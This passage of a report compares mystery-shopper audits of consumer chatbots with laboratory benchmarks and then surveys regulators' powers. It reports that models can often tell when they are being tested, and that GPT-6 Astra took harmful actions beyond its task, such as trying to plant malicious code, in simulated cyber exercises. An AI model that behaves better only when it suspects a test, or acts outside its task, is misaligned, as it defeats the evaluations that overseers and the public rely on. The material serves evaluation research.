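If the agency's chatbot got 128 of the 160 questions right, its score would be 80%, with a 95% interval from 73% to 85%. The auditor could reliably detect a gap of about 9 points between the two products, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between their results. Ranking subjects would be unwise, because 16 right answers out of 20 on a subject would give an interval from 58% to 92%.

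Even if none of the 160 answers could cause serious loss, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 1.9%. The Canadian tax chatbot received more than 657,000 questions in about two months of the 2026 filing season, which at that rate would mean about 12,000 harmful answers. The 40 traps might show what some of those answers look like, but not how often they occur.

To halve the margin of error, the auditor would need four times as many random questions. It might be better to spend the money on a second round after the agency updates its chatbot. The auditor could reuse the questions and spend perhaps 50 hours updating the answer key, which would reduce the cost to about £26,000. Half of the questions should stay unpublished until the second round, so that the agency cannot raise its score by correcting only the answers it knows the auditor will check.

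## How do these tests compare with laboratory evaluations?

An audit of 200 questions would take hundreds of hours and cover one version of a chatbot. A laboratory evaluation can put thousands of questions to a model in a few days, because software asks the questions and often marks the answers. But it usually tests the model without the product around it, on questions that experts wrote. A trial at Oxford University suggests how much this can matter. The models named a relevant illness 95% of the time on their own, but people who used them for help did so only about a third of the time.

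### OpenAI's health benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of marking the answers. OpenAI's health benchmark, HealthBench, contains 5,000 simulated conversations between a model and a patient or clinician, according to the health industry site HLTH (2025). The model being tested answers the last message in each one. OpenAI built it with 262 doctors from 60 countries. Each conversation has its own marking criteria, about ten on average. For a message about chest pain, one criterion might give credit for telling the user to call an ambulance.

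Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, checks the answers against the criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that its marks matched doctors' marks about as often as doctors' marks matched each other. Automatic marking makes it practical to run all 5,000 conversations on every new model. But GPT-4.1 could have the same weaknesses as the other OpenAI models it marks, and an average rate of agreement would not show that.

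In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, Shah, who works on another medical benchmark, MedHELM, calls marking against doctors' written criteria "a very good way to do such evaluations". But a checklist favours long answers, since every extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion. OpenAI corrects for this by taking 2.99 points off a HealthBench score for every 500 characters above 2,000, and adding points for shorter answers.

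The scores below are out of 100 and include that correction. They come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), which covers two models released for ChatGPT in August.

| Version of the benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 58.3 | 55.0 | 53.3 |
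| Hard (the most difficult conversations) | 36.6 | 31.4 | 28.7 |
| Consensus (criteria that doctors agreed on) | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.8 |
| Professional (questions from clinicians' work) | 64.7 | 54.0 | 44.1 |

Like the Which? scores, these figures are not shares of correct answers. Astra's score ranges from 37 to 96 depending on the version of the benchmark, so a score means little unless the reader knows which version it comes from. OpenAI believes that differences between the best models on the original HealthBench are close to being mostly noise, and recommends HealthBench Professional for tracking progress. That version is less relevant to the public because it covers clinicians' questions, and it is deliberately difficult. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) reports that about a third of its examples come from doctors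 trying to expose the models' weaknesses.

A reader also has to match the score to the right product. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 Luna a score of 55.7, nearly 12 points more than it gives the version released for ChatGPT in August. OpenAI used an earlier version of Luna in other products, and it may also have let the model reason for longer in the test with the higher score. Someone who relied on that score could overrate the ChatGPT version.

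### Fifty-one tax returns

*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested a narrower skill, calculating US federal tax returns. The researchers work at Column Tax, which makes tax calculation software, and they took 51 invented returns from the company's own tests. The model received every figure it needed, already sorted, with short instructions for each line of the main form. A program compared the most important lines with the correct return, and the model passed only if all of them matched exactly.

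Gemini 2.5 Pro got the most returns correct (32%), followed by Claude Opus 4 (27%), Gemini 2.5 Flash (26%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (23%). Gemini 2.5 Pro got 81% of individual lines right, but a single mistake often caused errors in the lines below it.

Some failures came from tiny errors. Claude Opus 4 used the percentage rates to calculate the tax on an income of $26,000 and got $2,789. The IRS requires people with incomes below $100,000 to use a printed table, which gives $2,792. When Bock and colleagues accepted any line within $5 of the right figure, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose to 52%. Exact marking is right for tax software, but an answer $3 out would have been good enough for a taxpayer who only wanted a rough figure.

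These scores date from July 2025 and do not measure current models. A newer benchmark, *TaxPraBen* (2026), covers tax practice in China. The New York Times still found large errors on American returns in March 2026, but it used different cases and a different measure.

Column Tax has a commercial interest in the result, because the paper concludes that people still need conventional tax software. That interest is very unlikely to have affected the marking, which a program did against a fixed answer, but it could have affected the choice of returns and the decision to make the exact score the main one. Bock and colleagues published their data, code and more lenient scores, so readers can judge these choices.

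Laboratory testers and mystery shoppers treat refusals differently. Bock and colleagues told the models that they were helping to test tax software, because the models sometimes refused to prepare what looked like a real return. A mystery shopper would have reported those refusals as a finding, because a real customer would have received them too.

### The two methods side by side

| | Mystery-shopper test | Laboratory evaluation |
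|---|---|---|
| What it tests | The whole product, as the public gets it | Usually the model alone, often without filters |
| Realism | High for the product, lower for the customer, whom a tester plays | Often low, with tidy questions that contain all the facts |
| Number of trials | Usually from six to a few hundred, and many more with automation | Often thousands |
| Reproducibility | Poor once the operator changes the product | Good while the same model and marking system remain available |
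| Independence | High, since testers need no permission | Varies, since developers run many of the tests themselves |
| Access to the system's internals | None | Can include the model's reasoning, early versions and versions without safeguards |
| Speed | Usually weeks or months | Often days, once the benchmark exists |
| Cost | Rises with every answer that a person marks | High to build, low to repeat |

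Some faults exist only in the product, such as ChatGPT Health's missing crisis banner or a therapy app's paywall. OpenAI developed ChatGPT Health alongside HealthBench, as Ramaswamy and colleagues note, but that benchmark scores only the model's answers.

Independence matters because organisations tend to judge themselves leniently, as Canada's tax agency did when its reviewers passed incomplete calls that the auditors failed. OpenAI wrote HealthBench, built the model that marks it and publishes the scores of its own models. Outside laboratories can repeat the test because the conversations and criteria are public, but they usually need the developer's cooperation to see how a model reasons. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, had three days with GPT-6 Astra before its release and could see the model's reasoning on two of those days.

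Published questions can end up in a model's training data and inflate later scores. Laboratory results can also contain mistakes. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores, nearly three weeks after publishing them, because it had set up the test wrongly. OpenAI was able to run the test again, but a consumer organisation that finds a mistake in its method two months later may no longer be able to test the same chatbot.

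### When people use the chatbot themselves

The Oxford study was a randomised trial in which 1,298 British adults responded to medical scenarios that doctors had written (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*). In one scenario, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends. Participants had to work out what might be wrong and what to do next, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital. The researchers assigned them either to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used their usual sources, mostly search engines.

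Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) gives the main results:

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models on their own | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. The second column matters more to a patient, who can safely go to hospital without knowing the name of the illness. It shows a fall of only about 12 points, compared with the better-known fall of 60 points in the first column. Even when they had all the facts, the models chose the wrong action in 44% of cases. People's own difficulties therefore explain most of the failure to name the illness, while weak advice from the models explains much of the failure to act correctly.

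The researchers read 30 of the conversations. People often gave incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. About half of the mistakes seemed to come from what users typed, according to The Star's *Advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. When one participant, whose scenario described gallstones, mentioned severe stomach pains that lasted an hour but not where they were or how often they came, the model suggested indigestion.

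Two other participants read the same description of a bad headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Neither knew how much a sudden onset mattered. One told GPT-4o about a "terrible headache", and it suggested rest in a dark room and painkillers. The other wrote that the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o advised going to the emergency department.

A mystery shopper with a script knows which facts matter, because whoever wrote the test has looked up the illness or the tax rule. The writer either puts the crucial fact in the question or has it ready in case the chatbot asks. Even testers who deliberately hold facts back have already worked out which ones matter. Testers also judge the reply as experts, whereas the Oxford participants had to pick the good advice out of a mixture of good and bad. A chatbot could therefore pass both HealthBench and a scripted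 mystery-shopper test and still be of little help to its users.

The FSA's 2012 bank test came closer to ordinary use, because its volunteers brought their own finances and had almost no script. A watchdog could similarly recruit people to consult a chatbot about their own problems, then ask what they intended to do. The Oxford trial asked participants this too, but gave them invented illnesses. Ethan Goh of Stanford University pointed out to the New York Times that people may describe their own symptoms differently.

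No known study has repeated the trial with 2026 models. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had retired the version it supplied, and that its current models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. More follow-up questions should help people who leave out a crucial fact, but may not help those who answer them wrongly or ignore the advice.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a comparison of 3,500 responses in which doctors rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those written by other doctors, who had unlimited time and internet access. This is good evidence that the answers have improved, but it doesn't contradict the Oxford result, because the raters judged the written answers, not what patients did after reading them. The Oxford models also did well at naming illnesses when tested on their own, but less well when people had to use them.

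Some researchers are trying to build this problem into laboratory evaluations. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's first, vague account and a question a model can answer safely. Doctors close this gap by asking questions. In an older outpatient study that the paper cites, the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the accepted diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients. The paper therefore tests whether a model asks the key questions first and corrects a patient's unsafe plan. Similarly, *CARE-Bench* (2026) argues that the best reply to someone who only says they feel dizzy may be a well-chosen question and a brief safety warning.

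These benchmarks can measure whether the chatbot does its part of the conversation well, but not how a frightened person will reply. Programs that simulate patients may not show this either. Bean and colleagues concluded that simulated conversations failed to predict the trouble real users had.

### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

Models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, which matters if they behave better when they detect a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models. The researchers, two of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real conversations, and asked each model to tell them apart.

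Each model's score measures how reliably it rated tests as more test-like than real conversations. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each company scored highest among that company's models.

A model may recognise a test only when asked about it, or recognise it without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when the AI Security Institute asked it after an interaction, but raised the subject unprompted in only 2.3% of cases. Because the question may prompt the model to identify a test, these figures don't establish how often it recognises one without saying so.

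A chatbot's suspicion that it is being tested distorts the result only if it is more common in tests than in real use and also changes the answers. Suppose a chatbot gives bad advice 10% of the time normally and 4% of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspects half of the test questions but only a tenth of real ones, the test will show a 7% error rate while customers get 9.4%. If more natural questions reduced the share it suspects in the test to 15%, the measured rate would be 9.1%, close to the rate customers get.

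Chatbots should be less likely to recognise a mystery shopper's test than a laboratory one. Mystery shoppers use the same website as everyone else, with its real search tools, and a one-line question about a tax deadline contains little to suggest a test. Elaborate invented situations are much easier to recognise. In Apollo Research's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much effort it put into reasoning. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not strong evidence about how the model behaves elsewhere.

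A model can still suspect a test when the wording is real. OpenAI replayed real conversations from 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to a coding tool, with Astra producing the next turn. Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of these replays, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra may have noticed that the software tools' replies were simulated. But some of the difference comes from Astra itself, because other models had produced the original traffic and GPT-5.6 Sol showed suspicion in only 2.8% of the same replays.

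Audits of advice chatbots also contain clues that could reveal a test to the model. Testers have good reasons to use new accounts with no history, supply neat profiles and plant errors in their questions. An auditor could check whether such clues affect the answers by asking some questions twice, once in a caller's own words and once in the tidy wording of an exam, and comparing the error rates. The effect would probably be small for factual questions, because detecting a test does not give a model information it lacks, such as the current savings limit. It could be larger for warnings and referrals to a crisis line, which a model can more easily add when it detects a test.

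### What only a laboratory can do

The clearest advantage of laboratory methods is scale. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* tested each model on 112 cases through a programming interface. Researchers ran most of the 1,680 trials within five days. Typing each case into a website by hand, at five minutes a case, would have taken 140 hours, not counting marking.

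Laboratory researchers can also separate causes by changing one thing at a time, which a mystery shopper can't do. Bock and colleagues repeated their tax-return test with five different limits on how much a model could reason before answering. Claude's results improved greatly with more reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stopped improving beyond a certain point.

Another advantage of laboratory evaluations is that developers can run them before release and fix faults before they harm anyone, whereas mystery shoppers have to wait until the public has the product.

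Dangerous abilities should be tested in a laboratory, for practical and ethical reasons. The AI Security Institute placed GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises that involved no real network. In 60 of 499 runs, the model took harmful actions outside its task, such as trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. It would be unethical to run such a test on real software projects. If a mystery shopper asked ChatGPT for help with such an attack and it refused, the refusal would show that the safeguards worked that day, but not what the model could do without them.

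### Using both methods

The methods work best when each supplies questions for the other. If a shopper gets a wrong answer about a savings limit, a laboratory can write fifty versions of the question, measure how often the error occurs, and run them again after the company changes the model. In the tax benchmark, models regularly failed on the child tax credit and the earned income tax credit, which both have complicated eligibility rules, so a public auditor with room for only 40 trap questions could start with those credits.

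Running the same questions through the product and the bare model can show how much the product contributes, which would help settle disputes like the one over Claude's election answers. OpenAI has published one such comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional inside OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 on its own, while answers written by doctors scored 43.7. Most of the product's lead over the doctors came from the software around the model, though according to the article, some of that gain may reflect how OpenAI built the benchmark.

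Neither mystery shopping nor benchmarking replaces a trial with ordinary users. Such trials are expensive, so a watchdog might run them only for a few situations where a bad decision would do the most damage, such as chest pain or a pension transfer, and use the other two methods for the rest.

### Do developers publish results for their products?

Developers publish many benchmark scores for their models but much less about how often their products mislead the public. OpenAI's reports on GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra give the results of many safety tests that the company ran without the product's safeguards. The company chose difficult cases for many of these tests and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. This is a sensible way to compare two models, but it does not show customers how often the product is likely to mislead them, which is the figure that matters most to them.

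OpenAI does check its products in use. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse in the company's simulated conversations about self-harm than the model it was replacing in ChatGPT. When OpenAI tried the new model with real users, it saw no increase in undesirable responses, so it released the model and promised to investigate the difference. It describes the live result in one sentence, without giving the number of conversations or the rate of bad answers, so outsiders can't tell whether the simulation overstated the problem or the live check was too weak to detect it.

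OpenAI has also published one figure for health answers across ChatGPT, which more than 230 million people a week use for health and wellness questions. In June 2026 it reported that the share of responses that its automatic monitors flagged for a possible factual error had fallen by 71% in two months, but it did not give the share itself. A fall of 71% could take the rate from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%. With billions of health messages a week, even a rate of 0.29% would mean millions of flagged answers. Operators can publish the rate itself, as the Canadian government has done for AI Answers.

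## What powers do these bodies have to test and to act?

Anyone can test a public chatbot by asking it questions, but only a body with legal powers can make a company hand over its records, correct its chatbot or pay a fine. OpenAI, for example, can keep its products' error rates private unless someone has the legal power to demand them. Most bodies can publish what they find, though officials have to respect business secrets and private testers risk being sued.

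Few bodies can test a chatbot as a customer, demand documents, order changes or fines, and publish their findings. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/2394* (2017) gives the EU's national consumer authorities all four powers, at least in cross-border cases. A public auditor can read a tax agency's internal records but cannot order the agency to do anything.

| Body | Test as a customer | Demand documents | Order a change or fine | Publish | Main legal text |
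|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor General of Canada | Yes | From federal bodies | No | Yes, to Parliament | Auditor General Act |
| Taxpayers' Ombudsperson, Canada | Yes | No | No | Yes | Government order of 2007 |
| Treasury inspector general for tax, US | Yes | From the IRS, and from others by subpoena | No | Yes | Inspector General Act |
| National Taxpayer Advocate, US | Yes | From the IRS | Can direct the IRS, but the IRS Commissioner can overrule | Yes, to Congress | Internal Revenue Code, sections 7803 and 7811 |
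| National consumer authorities, EU | Yes, under a cover identity | Yes | Yes | Final decisions | Regulation 2017/2394, Article 9 |
| Market surveillance authorities for AI, EU | Yes, under a cover identity | Yes | Yes | What users need to know | Regulation 2019/1020, Article 14; AI Act, Article 74 |
| Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), UK | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Consumer Rights Act 2015, Schedule 5; Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 |
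| Federal Trade Commission (FTC), US | Yes | Yes | Orders; fines mainly for breaking an order or rule | Yes | FTC Act, sections 5 and 6(b) |
| State attorneys general, US | Yes | Yes | Through the courts | Yes | State consumer protection laws |
| Consumer organisations | Yes, like any customer | Only through a court | Only through a court | Yes | Directive 2020/1828 (EU); Enterprise Act 2002 (UK) |

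### Public auditors and ombudsmen

The Auditor General of Canada has free access to the government information the office needs, and can require explanations from federal officials. Stadig, a partner at the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that the 2025 examination of the tax helplines was a performance audit under the Auditor General Act. Besides asking the chatbot Charlie six questions, the auditors could therefore have requested its transcripts and the tax agency's own test results.

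The Auditor General can only recommend changes, but an agency that answers to Parliament may well make them. Stadig reports that after the audit, the Canada Revenue Agency agreed to revise its system for evaluating telephone agents by September 2026 and to put quality ahead of productivity.

The Taxpayers' Ombudsperson has less power. The Canadian government created the post in 2007 by an order rather than an act of Parliament, and the Ombudsperson cannot force the Canada Revenue Agency to hand over records or follow advice. Recommendations go to the finance minister, or to the minister and the chair of the agency's board, according to *Taxpayers' Ombudsperson asks Canada Revenue Agency to strengthen its online resources* (Office of the Taxpayers' Ombudsperson, 2026). In April 2026, for example, the office asked the agency to improve its web pages so that fewer people need to telephone.

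In the United States, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration can see IRS records and subpoena documents from companies. In an audit of the IRS chatbot, the inspector general could therefore demand documents from the company that supplies it. But the inspector general cannot order the IRS to correct the chatbot, and the nine recommendations in the 2026 audit took effect only because the IRS accepted them.

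The National Taxpayer Advocate comes closer to being able to give orders. A Taxpayer Assistance Order can require the IRS to act, or to stop acting, in the case of a taxpayer facing significant hardship. A Taxpayer Advocate Directive concerns procedures that affect many people, and the Advocate could issue one about false answers in an IRS chatbot. The IRS would then have 90 days to comply with the directive, modify it or rescind it.

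The Advocate also reports directly to Congress. Neither the IRS nor the Treasury may review the report beforehand, except to check its statistics, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025). One of the ten most serious problems it lists is that the IRS does not accurately measure the quality of its telephone service, but none of the ten headings mentions chatbots.

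None of these four offices supervises commercial chatbots. The Canadian auditors could question public AI tools, but they could not have demanded the makers' records just to check the tools' tax advice. The American inspector general can issue subpoenas only for an inquiry into the IRS or its programmes. The Advocate publicly warned taxpayers about the chatbots in TurboTax and H&R Block's software, but could do little else about them.

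### Buying under a cover identity in the EU

Under Article 9 of Regulation 2017/2394, consumer authorities can make a test purchase "where necessary, under a cover identity", and can study, take apart or test what they buy. They can demand data from any company or person, wherever the data is stored, and enter a trader's premises. If they find a breach, they can fine the trader and order it to stop. They can also order a website or app to display a warning if nothing else would work and consumers face serious harm. Some countries give an authority these powers directly, while others require it to apply to a court.

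The European Parliament and Council limited the regulation to cases that cross a border, such as an Irish shop misinforming Dutch customers. If a Dutch shop misinforms only Dutch customers, the authority has to rely on its powers under Dutch law. The regulation also allows authorities to publish final decisions, orders and companies' commitments, and to name the companies involved. Whether they can name a company after a test alone depends on national law.

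Authorities in several countries can also run a joint check, called a "sweep" in Article 29 of the European Parliament and Council regulation, and may invite outside bodies to take part. A sweep could show whether chatbots answer worse in some EU languages than in others, as the therapy apps tested in the Netherlands did.

Officials have found it hard to use cover identities when they have to pay for something. In June 2024 the Dutch finance minister told the European Commission that officials could not make online payments, or open accounts that require bank details, without revealing who they were. The letter, *The power of authorities to use a cover identity* (Dutch Ministry of Finance, 2024), attributes this to EU anti-money-laundering rules, which require banks to send correct information about the payer with every transfer. The ministry had considered gift cards, anonymous credit cards,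 employees' own bank accounts and hired buyers, but found no permanent solution. Commission officials had suggested giving inspectors fake passports or identity cards, but the minister considered this neither proportionate nor feasible.

The Dutch complaint was that officials already had the power to make covert purchases but could not use it in practice. The Commission replied two months later that money-laundering rules do not prevent countries from allowing such purchases, which does not answer the complaint. In its *Letter from Ministry of Finance, Netherlands re the power of authorities* (2024), the Commission said an exception would need careful assessment and pointed to a review of the payment rules due by June 2027.

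This problem could affect tests of paid chatbots and of therapy apps that ask for money halfway through a conversation, but not tests of free chatbots. It probably matters less for a chatbot than for a small online shop, because a company with millions of subscribers is unlikely to notice one payment from a government account or to pass the payer's name to the model that writes the answers.

### Who enforces the rules across borders?

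EU law on unfair commercial practices covers any trader that targets consumers in the EU, including traders outside it, as the memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. Enforcing the law is harder, and an official report on Regulation 2017/2394, available on EU Monitor, says the regulation's shortcomings include difficulty dealing with traders outside the EU, slow procedures and the lack of straightforward fines.

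The Commission coordinates national authorities in large cases but cannot enforce the rules itself. In November 2026 it proposed a package that would let it investigate the most widespread breaches and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). Companies from outside the EU would have to appoint a legal representative there, and consumers would gain access to human customer service.

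According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission wants to replace the existing directive with a regulation because it can enforce only rules that apply directly, without each country first writing them into its own law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to agree, and the new rules would apply a year after they enter into force. The rules are therefore unlikely to help anyone with a complaint about a chatbot before 2028.

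### Market surveillance under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act takes its inspection powers from Regulation 2019/1020, a law written for physical products such as toys and machinery. Under Article 14 of that regulation, authorities can demand technical documents, acquire samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. They can also order a company to correct a product or take it off the market. Article 74 of the AI Act extends these powers to AI systems and allows officials to inspect and sample the systems remotely, so an official can test a chatbot online while posing as a customer.

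It is less clear what that official could enforce, because the AI Act contains no general duty to give correct advice. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI took effect in August 2026, according to *AI-telefonist moet zich voortaan direct prijsgeven* from the Dutch public broadcaster's NPO Radio 1. A tester can easily check for a breach. When a companion app told a Dutch tester in 2024 that it was human, the duty did not yet apply. The same reply today would be strong evidence for a case. For a large company, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

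The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate. Its list of high-risk systems includes those intended to influence how people vote and those that sort emergency patients by urgency, but not chatbots that explain savings accounts. The requirements for listed systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

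The Act also divides supervision by who built the product. If one company makes both the model and the chatbot, as with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, Article 75 gives the Commission's AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over the chatbot. National authorities supervise products such as a shop's chatbot that runs on another company's model. In the Netherlands, most of this work falls to the data protection authority, according to agentliability-co.pages.dev (2026), an unsigned compliance guide, but the Dutch law to implement the Act had not passed by June 2026.

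### The CMA's power to fine in Britain

In Britain, Schedule 5 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 allows officers of consumer enforcement bodies to buy products and to demand information. These bodies include local trading standards departments and the CMA, the main national consumer authority. Since April 2025, under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA has also been able to decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Previously it had to take the company to court, as trading standards departments still do.

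The 2024 Act bans false or misleading information that is likely to change a consumer's decision about a product. The ban clearly covers a retailer whose chatbot wrongly tells customers they have no legal right to a refund. General-purpose chatbots are a harder case. The ban extends to promoting another trader's product, so it might cover a chatbot that steers people to a refund company that charges for a service they could get free, especially if that company had paid for the link. But when ChatGPT accepts a user's mistaken figure of £25,000 for the ISA allowance, OpenAI is neither selling nor promoting an ISA. The CMA might have to argue that the bad answer misleads people about ChatGPT itself, for example because OpenAI had advertised it as a reliable source of financial help. Whether the answer counts as regulated advice is a separate question, which depends on the FCA's perimeter.

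### American regulators and the claims companies make

The FTC, the main American consumer regulator, already uses mystery shopping. In 2023 its staff called more than 250 funeral homes without identifying themselves, to check whether the homes gave their prices over the phone as the law requires. In January 2024 the FTC sent warning letters to 39 of them. Its staff could question chatbots just as easily.

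The FTC can also get information that mystery shoppers cannot. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can order companies to answer detailed questions for a study, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI about chatbots that act as companions. Its questions included how the companies test and monitor their chatbots for harm to children, before and after release. The answers could reveal error rates that the companies have never published.

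But these studies can be slow, and they do not by themselves require a company to change anything. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024. A chatbot would have gone through many versions in that time. To make a company change its product, the FTC has to bring a case against it, usually for unfair or deceptive conduct under section 5. Many cases end in a settlement, and a company that later breaks the resulting order can be fined more than $50,000 per violation.

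The FTC, for example, brought a case against DoNotPay, which advertised its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop making such claims without evidence. The FTC made the order final in February 2025.

In the DoNotPay case, the FTC could challenge the company's claim about the quality of its answers without showing how many were wrong. This makes a deception case much easier to bring against a company that boasts about its chatbot than against one that tells users to check every answer, even if the second company's chatbot makes more mistakes.

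State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the American states, can bring similar cases under state law, and most can demand documents before they sue. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose AI summarises hospital patients' records. The company had advertised fewer than one severe error per 100,000 summaries, and the attorney general concluded that this figure was probably inaccurate. The settlement imposed no fine but required the company to explain how it calculates such figures. In August 2025 the same office demanded documents from Meta and Character.AI to investigate whether they had misleadingly marketed chatbots as mental-health tools.

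### What can a consumer organisation do with its results?

A consumer organisation's main power is publicity. The Dutch Consumentenbond used its August 2026 poll to demand that customers always be able to reach a member of staff easily. Since May 2022, companies have had to display an email address and telephone number prominently on their websites, but the organisation complains that many do not, according to Hart van Nederland. Bad publicity can bring change quickly and without a regulator's order, as when Intuit changed its tax chatbot after a newspaper column.

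Publishing a bad result carries some legal risk. The loudspeaker maker Bose sued the publisher of Consumer Reports over a 1970 review that said the sound of instruments wandered "about the room". The US Supreme Court ruled for the publisher in 1984, because Bose had not shown that the reviewers knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. Other countries protect testers less, so saved transcripts matter for legal defence as well as accuracy.

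Under the Enterprise Act 2002, British consumer organisations that the government has designated, such as Which?, can also make a super-complaint to the CMA about a feature of a market that seems to be significantly harming consumers. The CMA must publish a reasoned response within 90 days. A similar procedure exists for complaints to the FCA about financial services.

A super-complaint can start a long process of reform, though the regulator does not have to agree with it. In 2016 Which? made a super-complaint to the Payment Systems Regulator about fraudsters tricking people into making bank transfers. Many banks signed a voluntary code on refunds in 2019, and refunds became compulsory in most cases in October 2024. Which? could base another super-complaint on its two chatbot tests. A super-complaint must concern a problem in a market, so evidence that all the leading tools share a fault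 would be more useful than one tool's worst answer.

In the EU, Directive 2020/1828 allows consumer organisations approved by a member state to bring representative actions in court on behalf of consumers. They can seek an order to stop a practice without having to prove that anyone lost money or that the company was at fault. If they have presented the evidence reasonably available to them, they can also ask the court to make the company disclose more. An organisation with 50 saved chatbot replies might obtain the company's internal records this way.

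The directive covers breaches of both consumer law and the AI Act, so an organisation could sue over a chatbot that pretends to be human. Winning compensation would be much harder. The organisation would need customers who had lost money because of an answer, and few people keep a copy of what a chatbot told them.

Approved organisations can also alert the authorities to suspected breaches. But Euroconsumers complains in its *CPC Network Position Paper* (2026) that authorities have no duty to keep them informed afterwards, and that this lack of information can obstruct private lawsuits. Euroconsumers also wants the Commission to have direct enforcement powers, which the Commission later proposed. American groups have no equivalent of a super-complaint. When the Consumer Federation of America and others asked the FTC and state officials in June 2025 to investigate therapy characters, those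 officials did not have to reply by any deadline.

### Do terms of service bind a tester?

AI companies' terms of service can restrict large tests. OpenAI's terms have forbidden users to extract answers automatically. Anthropic's consumer terms have forbidden access by bot or script, except through its developer interface or with permission. Typing 40 questions by hand does not break these rules, but using software to put 10,000 questions to the public website probably does.

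Testers who automate the public website risk losing their accounts. If they use the developer interface instead, the company can object that they did not test the product customers use, as Anthropic did over the American election test.

A company's terms of service do not override an official's statutory power to test. If EU law allows a consumer authority to buy a service under a cover identity, a company cannot remove that power by requiring users to give their real names. The company could still close the account if it noticed the test, though the authority might then demand the information directly.

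Consumer organisations, academics and newspapers have no such power, and agree to the same contract as other users. They seldom risk a large claim for damages, because a few hundred questions cost the company very little. They are more likely to lose access. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising, citing its rules on collecting data. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, for breach of contract over data the group had collected for reports critical of X. A judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed.

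Breaking a website's terms is also unlikely to be a crime in the United States. In 2020 a federal court found that researchers who planned to test recruitment sites for discrimination, using fake job-seekers and employers, would not violate the federal law against hacking by breaking the sites' terms. The Justice Department adopted a similar policy for prosecutors in 2022. Computer crime laws differ between countries, so a group that tests in several needs legal advice in each.

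*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies promise not to sue researchers, or close their accounts, if they test systems in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. The proposal mainly concerns people who probe for dangerous behaviour, whom companies have more reason to suspect. Mystery shoppers ask questions that customers ask anyway, so companies could grant them a simpler exception, such as permission to automate a few thousand ordinary questions a month. A company can withdraw a voluntary promise after a bad result, which a law would prevent.

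### How Dutch complaints became draft guidelines

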